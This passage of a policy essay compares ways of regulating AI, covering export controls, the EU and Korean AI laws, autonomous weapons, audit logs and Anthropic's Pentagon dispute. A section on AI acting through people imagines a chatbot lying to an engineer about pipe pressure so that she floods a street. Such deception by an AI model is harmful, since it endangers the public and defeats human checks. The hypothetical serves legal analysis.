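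The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic added safeguards (Washington Examiner, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick based the decision on a new evaluation of the risk of "diversion", meaning that the models might reach the wrong users (Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Anthropic restored access the next day (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

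The order restricted whole models, whatever people did with them. Customers who used Fable 5 to translate recipes, both foreign and American, lost access along with anyone who might have used it to attack a network. A target-based rule would have disrupted these users much less, but officials would have had to work out which targets needed protection. The government could act within days because it did not have to do that first.

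The episode is weak evidence about thresholds written into law. The government did not publish a compute level or test result that Anthropic could have used to know in advance that it was about to cross a threshold. A June executive order set up a voluntary framework for reviewing the most capable models. Just Security, a legal analysis site, notes that the order disclaimed any mandatory licensing and argues that the president could not have imposed a licence without authority from Congress. The government used existing powers for the export controls instead.

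In August the administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework but declined to publish it. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is voluntary "in name only". The think tank leans left and often opposes the administration, but developers who had watched Anthropic lose two products for nearly three weeks would have good reason to cooperate. With a published threshold, they would at least know which models the government wanted to see.

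### A capability nobody had listed

The cryptography findings of late 2026 are a better test, because developers discovered a dangerous ability before anyone had used it. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and don't affect the new American standards designed to resist quantum computers. The companies reported the weaknesses to the government and said they posed no immediate threat.

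A target-based rule would probably not have applied at this stage. A ban on using AI to attack banks would cover someone who exploits a flaw to steal money, but not a model that finds a flaw in a mathematical method, because the model hasn't acted on a bank or anything else. By the time someone used the flaw against a bank, many systems would be exposed at once. Testing gave defenders a warning, and Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to move their own systems to the new standards by mid-2027, years earlier than they had intended.

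Accounts differ on what the government asked for. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that after the laboratories informed the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the American government, the Trump administration asked them to pause this line of work. It was unclear whether all of them did. The NSA has since disputed reports that it asked for a pause, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026). In their statement, the companies do not mention a pause. Citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, they argue that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

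However, the companies have restricted access to the findings and are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop "new attacks on widely used cryptography". These limits apply only to cryptography, so the models can presumably still write software and do other mathematics. In June, by contrast, all of Anthropic's customers lost every use of two models. A capability test showed which target needed protection, and the companies could then use a much narrower restriction.

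The new boundary will still be hard to apply. In July, Anthropic published two attacks that its Claude Mythos Preview model helped find. One was on HAWK, a signature method that nobody had put into use, and the other was on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither affected any working system. Researchers study shortened ciphers to learn how much safety margin the full version has, so help with one might count as ordinary science or as progress towards an attack on widely used cryptography. The companies also accept that people come to trust cryptographic methods that survive attempts to break them. Too strict a safeguard would therefore stop defenders from doing useful tests.

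The episode supports capability testing more than compute thresholds. The companies described their tests as good practice and did not attribute them to a legal duty, and a less careful developer might have skipped them. A threshold that requires tests would help with such a developer, but it would not ensure that the testers look for the right ability.

### Laws that combine both kinds of rule

The EU and South Korea have each put both kinds of rule into a single law. Schwab and colleagues found that, of the twenty jurisdictions, only these two use a capability trigger to define which general-purpose AI they cover, and that no others legally require model developers to evaluate their models.

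Under the AI Act, the two sets of duties can fall on different companies. Suppose one company trains a model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, and another turns it into a tool for ranking job applicants. The first company has to test the model for dangers such as helping with biological weapons. The second will have to guard against discrimination and provide for human oversight once the duties for high-risk systems start. Neither company is well placed to do the other's job, because the developer doesn't know the employers and the toolmaker can't easily examine how the model was trained.

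A 2025 code of practice details the risks model developers should assess, including cyberattacks and loss of control, but it binds only the companies that signed it. Even so, of the eleven jurisdictions in the study with a body that evaluates AI, only the EU has one that can enforce anything based on what it finds, the European AI Office.

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. Like the EU's law, it lists sensitive uses, which it calls "high-impact" AI, including drinking water, nuclear facilities, hiring and loan decisions. It also requires developers to identify and reduce risks throughout the life of models above a compute threshold. The government set this threshold at 10²⁶ operations in an enforcement decree, along with other criteria. That is ten times the EU's figure, so a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations would face the stricter duties in the EU but not in Korea.

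The Korean law is also weaker in other ways. It does not name any catastrophic dangers, such as biological weapons, that developers must assess. By the end of July, it had not created a channel for reporting serious incidents, although the government was consulting on a notice that might partly do so. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, which is very little for a company that can afford to train such a model. The EU can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

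A law that combines both approaches still misses a small model that acts on something nobody has listed. For example, someone could use a modest open model to write thousands of blackmail letters without triggering the strict duties in either part of the AI Act. Criminal law covers the blackmailer, but only after the letters have gone out. The Commission can designate models below the threshold, which could help if officials notice such a model in time. But designation depends on the model having unusually dangerous abilities, and a model needs almost none to write a threatening letter.

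## How can a system permitted for one kind of target end up acting on another?

A law that lets AI act on some targets but not others works only if a permitted system keeps to the permitted targets. It might fail to do so in at least four ways: the system can mistake one thing for another, somebody can change its software after approval, it may never have had a particular target, or it can reach a forbidden target by persuading a person to act. Each problem has a reasonable remedy, but every remedy has a drawback.

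### Mistaken targets

Suppose an army may use an autonomous weapon against military vehicles only. The weapon searches an area that contains 50 of them and 10,000 other objects, such as cars, tractors and sheds. It detects 90% of the military vehicles and wrongly flags just 0.1% of everything else:

- correct engagements: 0.9 × 50 = 45
- wrong engagements: 0.001 × 10,000 = 10
- share of engagements that are wrong: 10 ÷ 55 ≈ 18%

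The manufacturer could truthfully advertise that the weapon ignores 99.9% of the things it should ignore. If the ten objects it wrongly attacks are cars carrying two people each, the weapon attacks 20 civilians, and a single bus could double that number. It attacks them without targeting a person, because its target profile represents only vehicles. The 45 correct attacks probably kill many of the crews too, which a rule about vehicles permits.

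A second search would go worse because only five military vehicles remain. If another 10,000 objects have moved into the area, the weapon would on average make 4.5 correct engagements and 10 wrong ones. Richard Moyes argues more generally, in a paper for Article 36, that each further use of force adds to the risk of hitting something unintended.

Armies have less reason to care about hitting the wrong target than about missing the right one. In *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, the computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that a weapon that works 80% of the time is good enough by military standards, because a commander can send three instead of one. If their failures are independent, at least one of the three succeeds 99.2% of the time, but sending three also creates three chances to hit the wrong target.

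Accuracy figures also need careful reading, because the same percentage can measure different things. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives a false-positive rate of 1.6% for Zvook, a Ukrainian network of microphones that listens for drones and missiles. This could mean that 1.6% of its alerts are false, which would be excellent. It could also mean that 1.6% of harmless sounds trigger an alert, in which case 10,000 such sounds would cause 160 false alarms. A warning system might still be usable at that rate, but a weapon with the same error rate would be disastrous.

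An army could require a closer match before the weapon fires. If this cut detection to 70% and false flags to 0.02%, the first search would produce 35 correct engagements and two wrong ones, so about 5% would be wrong, but ten more enemy vehicles would survive. Using the weapon where there are fewer other objects helps more. Even without the closer match, a search of an area with 500 other objects instead of 10,000 would produce 45 correct engagements and on average half a wrong one, so about 1% would be wrong. Moyes suggests forbidding such weapons where military and civilian objects that fit the profile are intermingled. This looks like the best remedy because it doesn't depend on better software. However, it prevents the army from using the weapon near towns and busy roads, so an enemy who knows the rule will park there.

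A strike in July 2026 shows another kind of error. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports, citing a New York Times investigation, that a Russian drone killed three people near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. Ukrainian officials and experts say operators sent the drone towards the station and it picked its final target itself. Its developers had reportedly trained it to recognise propane tanks. It failed to get around a nearby building and exploded there.

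If this account is right, the drone's recognition software may have worked, and the people died because of a navigation failure. A ban on targeting people would not have covered the drone, since propane tanks are objects. The Red Cross's companion rule would have covered it, because a propane tank at a petrol station is not military by nature. The evidence comes from one side in the war, and Meduza's *NYT* (2026) notes that the newspaper's article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three.

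### Changing the target in software

A target profile is software, so an army can change it after approval and copy the new version to thousands of weapons. To change what sets off mines, someone has to fit or remove a part on each mine.

In March 2025, CSIS described recognition modules smaller than a bar of soap that fit small attack drones, long-range drones and gun turrets on ground vehicles. Ukrainian companies prefer small models trained on small datasets, partly because they can retrain such models quickly. When a new type of drone appears, the Zvook team needs about a week to collect enough recordings of it, and then updates every listening station remotely. Zvook only gives warnings, but there is no obvious reason why adding a category to a weapon's target list would take much longer.

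Most drones with machine vision haven't needed such a list. The Institute for the Study of War explained in June 2025 that these drones stored an image of a target and followed it, but could not tell targets apart by themselves. Such software could probably follow a soldier as well as a truck, so it was entirely up to the pilot to distinguish people from vehicles. According to Meduza, following a target in this way was still the only large-scale use of machine vision in August 2026, though both armies were testing drones that choose their own targets.

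One such test may have happened earlier. Сизов (2026), in *Вперше росіян на полі бою знищів український ШІ безпілотник*, relays a New Scientist report in which the developer Oleksandr Kokhanovskyi describes an experiment near Bakhmut about two years before. The drones entered a set area, lost contact with their operators, then searched for targets and attacked them unaided. Afterwards there were destroyed vehicles and dead Russian soldiers in the area. It is unclear from the account whether the software was looking for soldiers or they died because they were near vehicles, and whether a ban on targeting people would apply depends on the answer.

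The data and skills used to build these systems aren't specific to one kind of target. Hale (2026) reports in *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used* that the American company Enabled Intelligence will use the footage to train drones. Сизов describes the collection as covering vehicles and general activity on the ground. Militarnyi's *Russia Gives Drone Developers Access to a Large Video Dataset* reports that Russia's defence ministry has given the country's drone developers access to combat data. Kakissis (2026) recounts in *Both Russia and Ukraine are using AI-powered drones on the battlefield* that one Ukrainian supplier of image recognition for attack drones previously made cameras for watching pets. An article from the U.S. Army War College describes a future no man's land full of drones programmed to destroy "anything that moves", without distinguishing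 between people and vehicles.

The natural remedy is to approve a weapon together with its profile and to review it again when the profile changes. Moyes would ban profiles that change during an operation, but allow changes between operations if someone has approved the new profile and the commander understands it. He also warns that a government could approve a weapon that rewrites its own profile, and later argue that no further review is needed because the weapon itself has not changed.

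The main drawback of reviewing every retrained model is delay. If the enemy changes its camouflage every few weeks, a six-month review leaves an army with an outdated weapon, which may also make more mistakes. A workable compromise might let engineers retrain a model within an approved category, such as tanks, and require a full review only for a new category. Retraining can still have side effects, so each version should also pass a fixed test on images that include people and civilian vehicles. The test would probably take hours instead of months. CSIS reports that Ukraine's defence ministry already keeps a separate set of test images to measure false positives.

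Governments could also set a minimum weight and explosive payload for autonomous weapons, since software cannot change either. Russell describes a private meeting in late 2019 at which supporters and opponents of these weapons considered this idea. It would ban small drones for killing individuals but allow autonomous tanks and submarines. An inspector could check the weight with a scale. But larger warheads do more harm to bystanders, and the United Kingdom has argued that new technology can protect civilians in cities through smaller explosions. Russell also thinks that setting such a limit would in practice mean accepting that machines may decide whom to kill, and that manufacturers would constantly press to lower it.

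### Models without a particular target

A customer can use a general-purpose model on a new kind of target without modifying it, so a target-based rule has to bind the customer or rely on the supplier to forbid certain uses in its terms.

The EU's AI Act mostly binds the customer. As Wang and colleagues explain, under Article 25 a company that substantially modifies a system or changes its purpose can take on the legal duties of a provider. This makes sense for a software firm that builds a hiring tool on somebody else's model, but less sense for a small bakery whose owner pastes applicants' CVs into a chatbot. The owner may have become the provider of a high-risk system, and is in no position to document how the model works. The original provider normally has to help unless it clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one, which gives suppliers a good reason to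 include that restriction in their terms.

Making the supplier liable for everything has its own problems. Wang and colleagues point out that courts generally limit liability to foreseeable harm, and do not hold telephone makers responsible for crimes people plan by phone. American product law treats the supplier of a component leniently unless the component is defective or the supplier took a substantial part in building it into the product. But this rule depends on telling the component from the product, which is hard once another company has fine-tuned the model. Wang and colleagues still don't absolve suppliers, because suppliers are few and keep considerable control over their systems.

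How much control sellers keep depends on what they sell. The drones that struck Zaporizhzhia used Nvidia's Jetson Orin, a small computer for robots that costs a few hundred dollars. According to The Insider, Nvidia said it doesn't sell the part in Russia and can't track every unit that others resell. The same module runs the Vector, a reconnaissance drone that a German company supplies to Ukraine. Conditions of sale did little to control how the module was used. The developer of a model whose weights anyone can download has similarly little control, whereas a company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for forbidden uses and close accounts.

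The main duty should probably fall on whoever connects the model to the target. A water company that gives an agent the password to its pump controller knows it is doing so and can refuse. This places little burden on the supplier, but every water company, hospital and bank then needs somebody who understands what access an agent should have. The duty also does not help the forty applicants to the bakery, because the owner did not connect the model to anything.

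### Acting through a person

Suppose an AI cannot operate a valve but can message the engineer who does. It tells her that pressure in a pipe is dangerously high and that she should open the valve at once. She opens it and floods a street. A rule against AI control of the valve doesn't obviously apply, because the engineer, not the AI, opened it.

If the rule follows the chain of causes, it has to stop somewhere. Consider how the AI's part might vary:

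1. It sends the command to the valve directly.
2. It lies to the engineer about the pressure, and she believes it.
3. It sincerely recommends opening the valve, and she has followed every recommendation for a year without checking.
4. It answers her general question about how valves work, and months later she opens the wrong one.

Many legal systems treat a free and informed human decision as breaking the causal chain between an earlier act and the harm. This principle works well at both ends of the list. The engineer in the second case was not informed, so a rule should treat that case much like the first. In the fourth case she made her own decision, and a rule that covered it would also cover textbooks.

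The third case is harder. The European court's approach to credit scores, which asks how strongly the lender relies on them, would probably cover it, and a nominal human sign-off should not count for more at a waterworks than at a bank. But if the engineer has her own pressure gauge and simply doesn't look at it, it is hard to say that the AI acted on the valve. A reasonable limit is to treat the AI as acting only when the person had neither the information nor the time to judge its advice. Applying that test requires an investigation after the event, with records of what the AI wrote and what the engineer could see. The investigation would help to assign blame and deter careless companies, but it would come too late to protect the street.

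Prevention has to happen at the valve, where the plant could require an independent gauge to confirm the pressure or a second person to agree. Keeping a second person on duty for all 168 hours of the week takes more than four full-time workers, which a small utility may not be able to afford. Requiring the second person only when a command is outside the normal range would be much cheaper. Either rule would slow the response to a real emergency, and a persuasive enough message could fool both people.

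### Four ways to word the rule

Legislators can tie a rule to what a system is designed for, what it can do, what someone uses it on, or what harm it does. The table shows a ban on AI that attacks people or controls a water supply, worded in each of these ways.

| Case | Designed for | Capable of | Used on | Harmful in effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-vehicle weapon mistakes a bus for an army truck | Not covered | Covered | Unclear, since nobody chose the bus | Covered |
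| Army retrains an anti-vehicle drone to find people | Covered only if retraining counts as design | Covered, perhaps even before the retraining | Covered once launched at people | Covered once someone is hurt |
| Company connects a general-purpose agent to its pumps | Not covered | Covered, even before the connection | Covered | Covered only if harm follows |
| Chatbot tricks an engineer into opening a valve | Not covered | Covered | Probably not covered | Covered |
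| Earliest moment anyone can apply the rule | Before sale | Before sale | At deployment | After the harm |

A ban on any system "capable of" acting on a prohibited target would cover every case, but it would also cover an agent that only ever drafts emails, so it would be a terrible ban. Britain raised this objection to a broad reading of the mine treaty, and it is stronger for AI than it was for mines with sensitive fuzes. The wording causes fewer problems in a definition that imposes few duties, such as the one the expert group on autonomous weapons adopted in September 2026.

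A test of "harmful in effect" is fair to harmless systems, but it applies only after the harm is done. It suits compensation and is nearly useless against a disaster that nobody could compensate for. The Red Cross's phrase "designed or used" covers the retrained drone at launch, and should cover it at the factory if the maker did the retraining. A water rule with similar wording would cover the agent when it acts on the pumps. "Designed or used" still doesn't cover the mistaken bus or the tricked engineer, and liability for effects is probably the best way to deal with those cases.

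Two older treaties combine tests in ways that could help. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 deals with a similar general-purpose problem, because many poisons have ordinary uses. Armies have used chlorine to kill, for example, but it also disinfects drinking water. Under the convention's *general purpose criterion*, every toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, medicine or protection against chemical attack, and the types and quantities are consistent with that purpose. A waterworks could justify holding several tonnes of chlorine, but not a litre of sarin. The treaty also lists particular chemicals, but only to determine which ones inspectors monitor, so a newly invented poison is illegal as a weapon even if it is not listed.

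An AI rule could borrow the second half of this test by asking whether a system's access fits its stated purpose. A hiring tool that has the password to a pump controller would fail, regardless of how its provider describes it. The analogy is weaker for the model itself. A company's suspicious quantity of a chemical can be evidence of bad intent, but a general-purpose model's excess abilities are not, because such a model always has far more abilities than any one customer needs.

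The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions bans weapons that scatter many small bombs, called submunitions, over a wide area. It exempts a weapon with fewer than ten submunitions if each one weighs more than four kilograms, is designed to "detect and engage a single target object", and has electronic mechanisms to destroy itself and to deactivate itself. The German SMArt 155 artillery shell, which releases two submunitions that search for armoured vehicles, is a well-known example of an exempt weapon.

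The words "single target object" would be a weak restriction on their own, because they depend on what the weapon is designed to do and do not require the object to be military. But the treaty also requires features that an inspector can count or weigh, and these limit the damage when the sensor is wrong. A shell with two submunitions can hit at most two wrong targets. In the earlier example of 55 engagements, a similar limit on numbers would cap the wrong engagements, however bad the software was. The drawback is that the army needs more shells, and some accurate weapons just over a limit become illegal.

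### Leaving out whole users

Careful wording makes no difference to users whom the law exempts. The AI Act does not apply to systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether the user is a ministry or a private contractor. Software that picks out a face in a crowd can therefore be banned or high-risk when the police use it, but exempt when an intelligence service uses it to find the same person.

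The EU's AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military or national security purposes because EU treaties leave national security to the member states and, according to the act's preamble, international law is the better framework for military AI. Several governments would also probably have rejected an act that covered their armies. The act still covers products sold for both civilian and military purposes, and military systems lent to the police, even temporarily, because their purpose is not exclusively military.

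The preamble's argument depends on international law having adequate rules, but the negotiations on autonomous weapons have so far added no binding ones. An agency also has an interest in describing ordinary policing as national security, and secrecy makes that description hard to challenge. A more careful exemption would waive only the duties that conflict with secrecy, such as public registration, and keep the others, such as testing for errors. Armies would then have to accept some outside authority over what counts as an adequate test, which is probably why governments preferred the simpler exemption.

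The Chemical Weapons Convention exempts purposes rather than users, but this has caused problems too. Law enforcement is one of its permitted purposes, mainly so that police can use tear gas. In 2002, Russian forces pumped an anaesthetic gas into a Moscow theatre to end a hostage crisis, and more than 120 hostages died. The treaty's members did not decide until 2021 that spraying such chemicals, which act on the central nervous system, is not legitimate law enforcement. They were able to make that decision because the treaty already covered the police.

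## Can anyone check that target-based rules are obeyed?

The Chemical Weapons Convention has a permanent staff of inspectors who visit factories and storage sites. The Ottawa Convention has no inspectors and relies on governments to report on themselves and be willing to challenge each other. In practice, campaigners and journalists have done much of the checking.

### How the mine treaty works without inspectors

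Article 7 of the Ottawa Convention requires a new member to file its first report within 180 days and update it by 30 April each year. The report must list the government's anti-personnel mines by type and quantity and, as far as possible, the locations of its minefields. It also describes each type's fuze, size and explosive, and includes colour photographs. These details could help an outsider match a mine found years later to a declared stockpile. But a government lists only the mines it considers anti-personnel, so one that applies the design test could omit thousands of tilt-rod mines without lying.

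Under Article 8, a member that doubts another's compliance can send a request for clarification through the UN Secretary-General, and the other government has 28 days to reply. If the reply is unsatisfactory, the members can discuss it at their next meeting and vote by simple majority to send up to nine experts on a fact-finding mission. The experts must give at least 72 hours' notice, which is long enough for a government to empty a storeroom but probably not to clear a minefield. They can normally stay for up to 14 days in the country and seven at any one site. The host may restrict access to protect sensitive equipment, as long as it makes every reasonable effort to show compliance in another way.

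Governments have barely used these procedures. Thailand's request in July 2025 appears to be the first by any member since the treaty took effect in 1999, and no fact-finding mission seems to have preceded it. Thailand's Ministry of Foreign Affairs asked for an explanation of mine explosions near the Cambodian border, and its follow-up letter in August listed four.

Thailand later told the treaty's members that seven of its soldiers had lost legs, that regional observers had found the mines to be freshly laid, and that a video showed Cambodian personnel training with a type of mine that Cambodia holds. Thailand's Public Relations Department published the statement as *Evidence Confirms Landmines along Thai-Cambodian Border Were Newly Planted by Cambodia*. Cambodia insisted that the mines were old, according to The Nation's *Sihasak slams Cambodia, saying its explanations are unacceptable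 over newly planted landmines*. Thailand replied that Cambodia had not addressed the specific incidents, and called for an independent fact-finding mission, as The Nation reported in *Thailand tells Ottawa Convention meeting that Cambodia violated landmine ban*. Thailand is not a neutral witness, but independent experts could examine the mines and probably settle how old they are, though it would be harder to establish who laid them.

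A clearer case came to light in Yemen without any formal request. Yemen had reported in 2002 that it had destroyed its mine stockpile. In 2011, during the uprising against President Saleh, Republican Guard troops laid anti-personnel mines at Bani Jarmooz, near the capital, and villagers stepped on them. Journalists and Human Rights Watch publicised the injuries in 2013, and that November the government admitted a violation. Yemen's annual reports had not revealed the risk, because according to them it had no mines left to lay.

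Checking what sets off a landmine is slow, and it began only after people had been hurt. It is possible because a mine stays where soldiers put it, so someone can dig it up and examine it. Software that selects a target may leave nothing behind to examine.

### What an inspector would need to see

Training compute is the easiest thing to observe from outside. At its rated speed, one Nvidia A100 chip would need about 10,000 years to perform 10²⁶ operations, so a developer might run 20,000 of them for six months. At 400 watts each, the chips alone would draw 8 megawatts, as much as several thousand homes. The electricity company and the chip supplier would know about a customer of that size. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, adds that many steps in the AI supply chain depend on only one to three companies. By contrast, each of the sensitive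 goods that nuclear suppliers control has between six and 59 manufacturers.

Electricity use shows only that the chips are busy, and they could be running an existing model for customers instead of training a new one. Telling the two apart requires the data centre's records. Heim and Koessler point out that a cloud company can confirm how much compute a customer used without revealing the customer's methods. Cloud companies already have much of this information, but their records don't help with checking developers that own their data centres.

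Most of the stronger methods are still proposals. Belfield would give every advanced chip an identity number in a registry, check at random that chips are where their owners say, and have the largest data centres file anonymised usage reports. An auditor could send a cryptographic puzzle to randomly chosen chips, and a chip that failed to answer in time might be busy with an unreported training run. Belfield expects such institutions to take years or decades to build, and accepts that they would be much less attractive if developers learned to train models across many sites or with far less compute. An auditor also couldn't use these methods to check what a model acts upon after training.

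Capability-based rules rely on test results, and developers heavily influence who tests their models and what the testers may publish. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose independent audits in which auditors can examine confidential material, such as training processes, and interview staff. They define four levels of assurance. The first is roughly the best anyone achieves today. At the second, auditors would see more and rely less on the company's own statements. The top two levels are not yet feasible, and only at the fourth could auditors rule out serious deception by the company. Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that test or audit AI, so they could be expected to want more audits, but this also makes their pessimism about the higher levels more credible.

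Brundage and colleagues also warn that an audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep changing their models and the software around them. They would attach conditions to each finding so that it lapses automatically when, for example, the developer releases a new version. This would suit target-based rules too. However, these audits examine the developer, and the one who breaks a target-based rule may well be a customer who has connected the model to a pump.

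An inspector checking a target-based rule would want to know which software is running, what it is allowed to access and what it has done.

The software is fairly easy to identify. A *hash* is a short string of characters computed from a file by a standard formula, and changing even one letter of the file produces a completely different string. An authority could record a valve controller's hash when approving it, and an inspector could later compare that with the hash of the installed copy. Engineers have long checked software updates this way. The method works well for a valve controller but poorly for a general-purpose agent, because the same files can be used to sort emails or run pumps.

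For an agent, permissions are more informative. A water plant can list the accounts that can send commands to its pumps. Many companies already review such lists for security reasons. But an administrator can grant access in a minute and withdraw it before an inspector arrives, so the inspector also needs logs of the commands and of every change in permissions.

### Employers and banks

Civil regulators can demand records. The EU's AI Act lets market surveillance authorities see a provider's documentation and, in limited cases, its source code. Anyone with reason to think a company has broken the act can complain to them. These powers depend on competent officials, as New York City's weak enforcement of its hiring law shows. The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs may also be too short. A rejected job applicant seldom learns who else the software rejected, and a pattern of discrimination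 might become obvious only after a year of decisions.

A regulator can test a hiring tool without relying on the employer's records by submitting pairs of invented applications that are identical except for the name. Researchers have tested human recruiters this way for decades. If the tool advances 300 of 1,000 applications with men's names and 210 of 1,000 with women's, the impact ratio is 0.7, however much weight the employer claims to give the score. The method would work less well for loans, because a credit agency has no file on an invented person.

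### Plants and exchanges

When an AI has to act through a connection that someone else controls, that party can keep a separate log. If the AI supplier's log shows 40 commands to a pump and the plant's log shows 43, someone has to explain the three extra commands, and neither side can hide the difference by editing only its own records.

The log also has to identify who sent each command. At the waterworks in Oldsmar, Florida, where the lye setting jumped in 2021, computers shared one password for remote access. When a password is shared, a log can show that the setting changed without showing who changed it. An AI agent should therefore have its own account and no access to staff passwords.

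But the operator may be the one breaking the rule, in which case it has little reason to preserve the evidence. US financial regulators address this with a central database, the Consolidated Audit Trail. Brokers and exchanges report orders for listed shares and options to it, so an investigator can trace a trade without relying on one firm's records. Waterworks and power stations generally have no equivalent. Building one would be expensive, and a central record of how a country's pumps and switches work would attract hackers. A small utility could instead store copies of its logs with an outside company, under terms that don't let the utility have them deleted.

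### Weapons in the field

An inspector who examines an autonomous weapon cannot know what it will attack later, because the army can install a new target profile overnight. Comparing software hashes would reveal a change only if the inspector kept coming back, and an army at war is unlikely to let foreigners examine its drones every week.

Governments therefore rely mostly on their own lawyers. Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires its member states to determine whether using a new weapon would break international law. Even if a government promised to review a weapon again for each new category of target, other governments would have trouble checking that it did, because few publish their reviews. If a government published a target profile, its enemies would know what to disguise.

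An army could instead deposit the hash of each approved version with a neutral body. The hash reveals nothing useful about the software. If somebody later captured a drone intact and could read its memory, they could hash its software and compare the result with the deposited hash. A mismatch would show that the army had changed the software since the review, although the change might only have fixed a navigation fault.

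A *sealed log* extends this idea to what the weapon did. The system computes a hash from each entry and the previous hash, so the latest hash depends on the whole sequence. Suppose an army deposits the latest hash every night. In March one of its drones destroys a bus, and in June investigators ask for that day's log. If an officer has since deleted the entry about the bus, the remaining entries no longer produce the hash deposited in March. Sealed logs exist in civilian computing but are still a proposal for autonomous weapons. The physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann suggested something similar for these weapons in 2013.

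Sealing a log prevents undetected changes, but it does not ensure that the entries are true or complete. An army could also fly some drones without logs. A single-use drone usually destroys its memory when it hits its target. It could transmit the log first, but armies want autonomous drones largely because jamming cuts the communication link. An army may also have legitimate reasons to keep its logs secret, so a refusal to open them would be weak evidence of a violation.

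That leaves investigation after an attack. Investigators can identify a drone and its computer from wreckage, as they did after several Russian strikes in Ukraine, but they can seldom tell whether a person chose the target. A drone that hits a bus under a pilot's control does the same damage as one that selects the bus on its own, and only the second could break a rule on autonomous targeting. Investigators may therefore prove that civilians died without being able to prove that anyone broke the rule. A pattern would be better evidence, such as dozens of strikes on people in places where jamming made a pilot's control almost impossible, but it would emerge only after those strikes had happened.

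A ban on autonomous weapons that target people would be hard to verify, which is a serious weakness, though perhaps not a fatal one. The law against attacking civilians is also hard to verify, and governments still think it worth having. A ban could keep manufacturers from advertising such weapons openly, and it would give soldiers and engineers a clear rule whose violations they could report. But it would do little to reassure a government that worries about its enemy cheating.

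### Anthropic and the Department of Defense

A supplier can also try to enforce limits on how its customers use a model. The best test so far is Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. Anthropic had supplied its Claude models to the department's classified networks. Amodei (2026) explains in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that Anthropic's contracts had never included mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

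The surveillance limit is target-based. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, supports lawful foreign intelligence work but objects to mass surveillance of Americans, partly because the government can legally buy detailed records of their movements and web browsing without a warrant. The weapons limit depends on human control. Amodei thinks fully autonomous weapons may eventually be critical for national defence, but that today's models are too unreliable for them.

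Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which quotes a later court opinion at length, gives a fairly clear sequence of events. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March, Hegseth determined that using Claude in the department's systems was a "significant supply chain risk", and officials then ordered Claude removed within 180 days.

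The department had a reasonable concern, since elected governments normally decide which lawful military operations to carry out, and a model that refused to work halfway through one could get people killed. Anthropic answered that it could not interfere like that. According to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026), the company told the court that it has no visibility into how a model is used and no "kill switch" once the department deploys it.

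This answer is a problem for anyone who hopes suppliers will police their customers. If Anthropic couldn't see how the department used Claude, it had no direct way of knowing whether the department had crossed either line. Asking was risky too, since one of the department's complaints was that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Media reports in the court record linked this to the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, but the complaint still gives other suppliers a reason not to ask how their customers use their models.

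A supplier can also train its model to refuse certain tasks, which doesn't require seeing how customers use it. But a model that receives a table of phone records may be unable to tell whether they belong to Americans, so it might refuse to help with a lawful foreign investigation or assist an unlawful domestic one.

Hegseth had used two laws against Anthropic, and courts ruled differently on each. In August a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one designation as "unlawful retaliation", as Kelley (2026) reported in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority read the law as covering any supplier that could manipulate a product to deny its function, even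 if its motives were good. The dissenting judge thought Congress had not meant the law to cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of its own restrictions.

Anthropic petitioned the appeals court on 13 October. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted on 20 November that the full court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018. But a win might not bring the Pentagon back as a customer, and a supplier's limits matter less when the customer can easily switch to a supplier with weaker ones. Emil Michael, a Pentagon official, said in September that about 90% of the classified work had already moved to other companies' models, as Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. Michael also said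 that relying on a single model had been a mistake.

OpenAI reached an agreement with the department the day after Anthropic refused. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes an arrangement in which the models run only in the cloud, OpenAI operates its own filters, and some of its staff have security clearances. OpenAI expects this to let it "independently verify" that the department respects its limits. The arrangement physically prevents one important use, because a model in the cloud cannot steer a drone that has lost its connection. But it might not prevent an officer from asking the model for a list of targets and loading the list into a drone.

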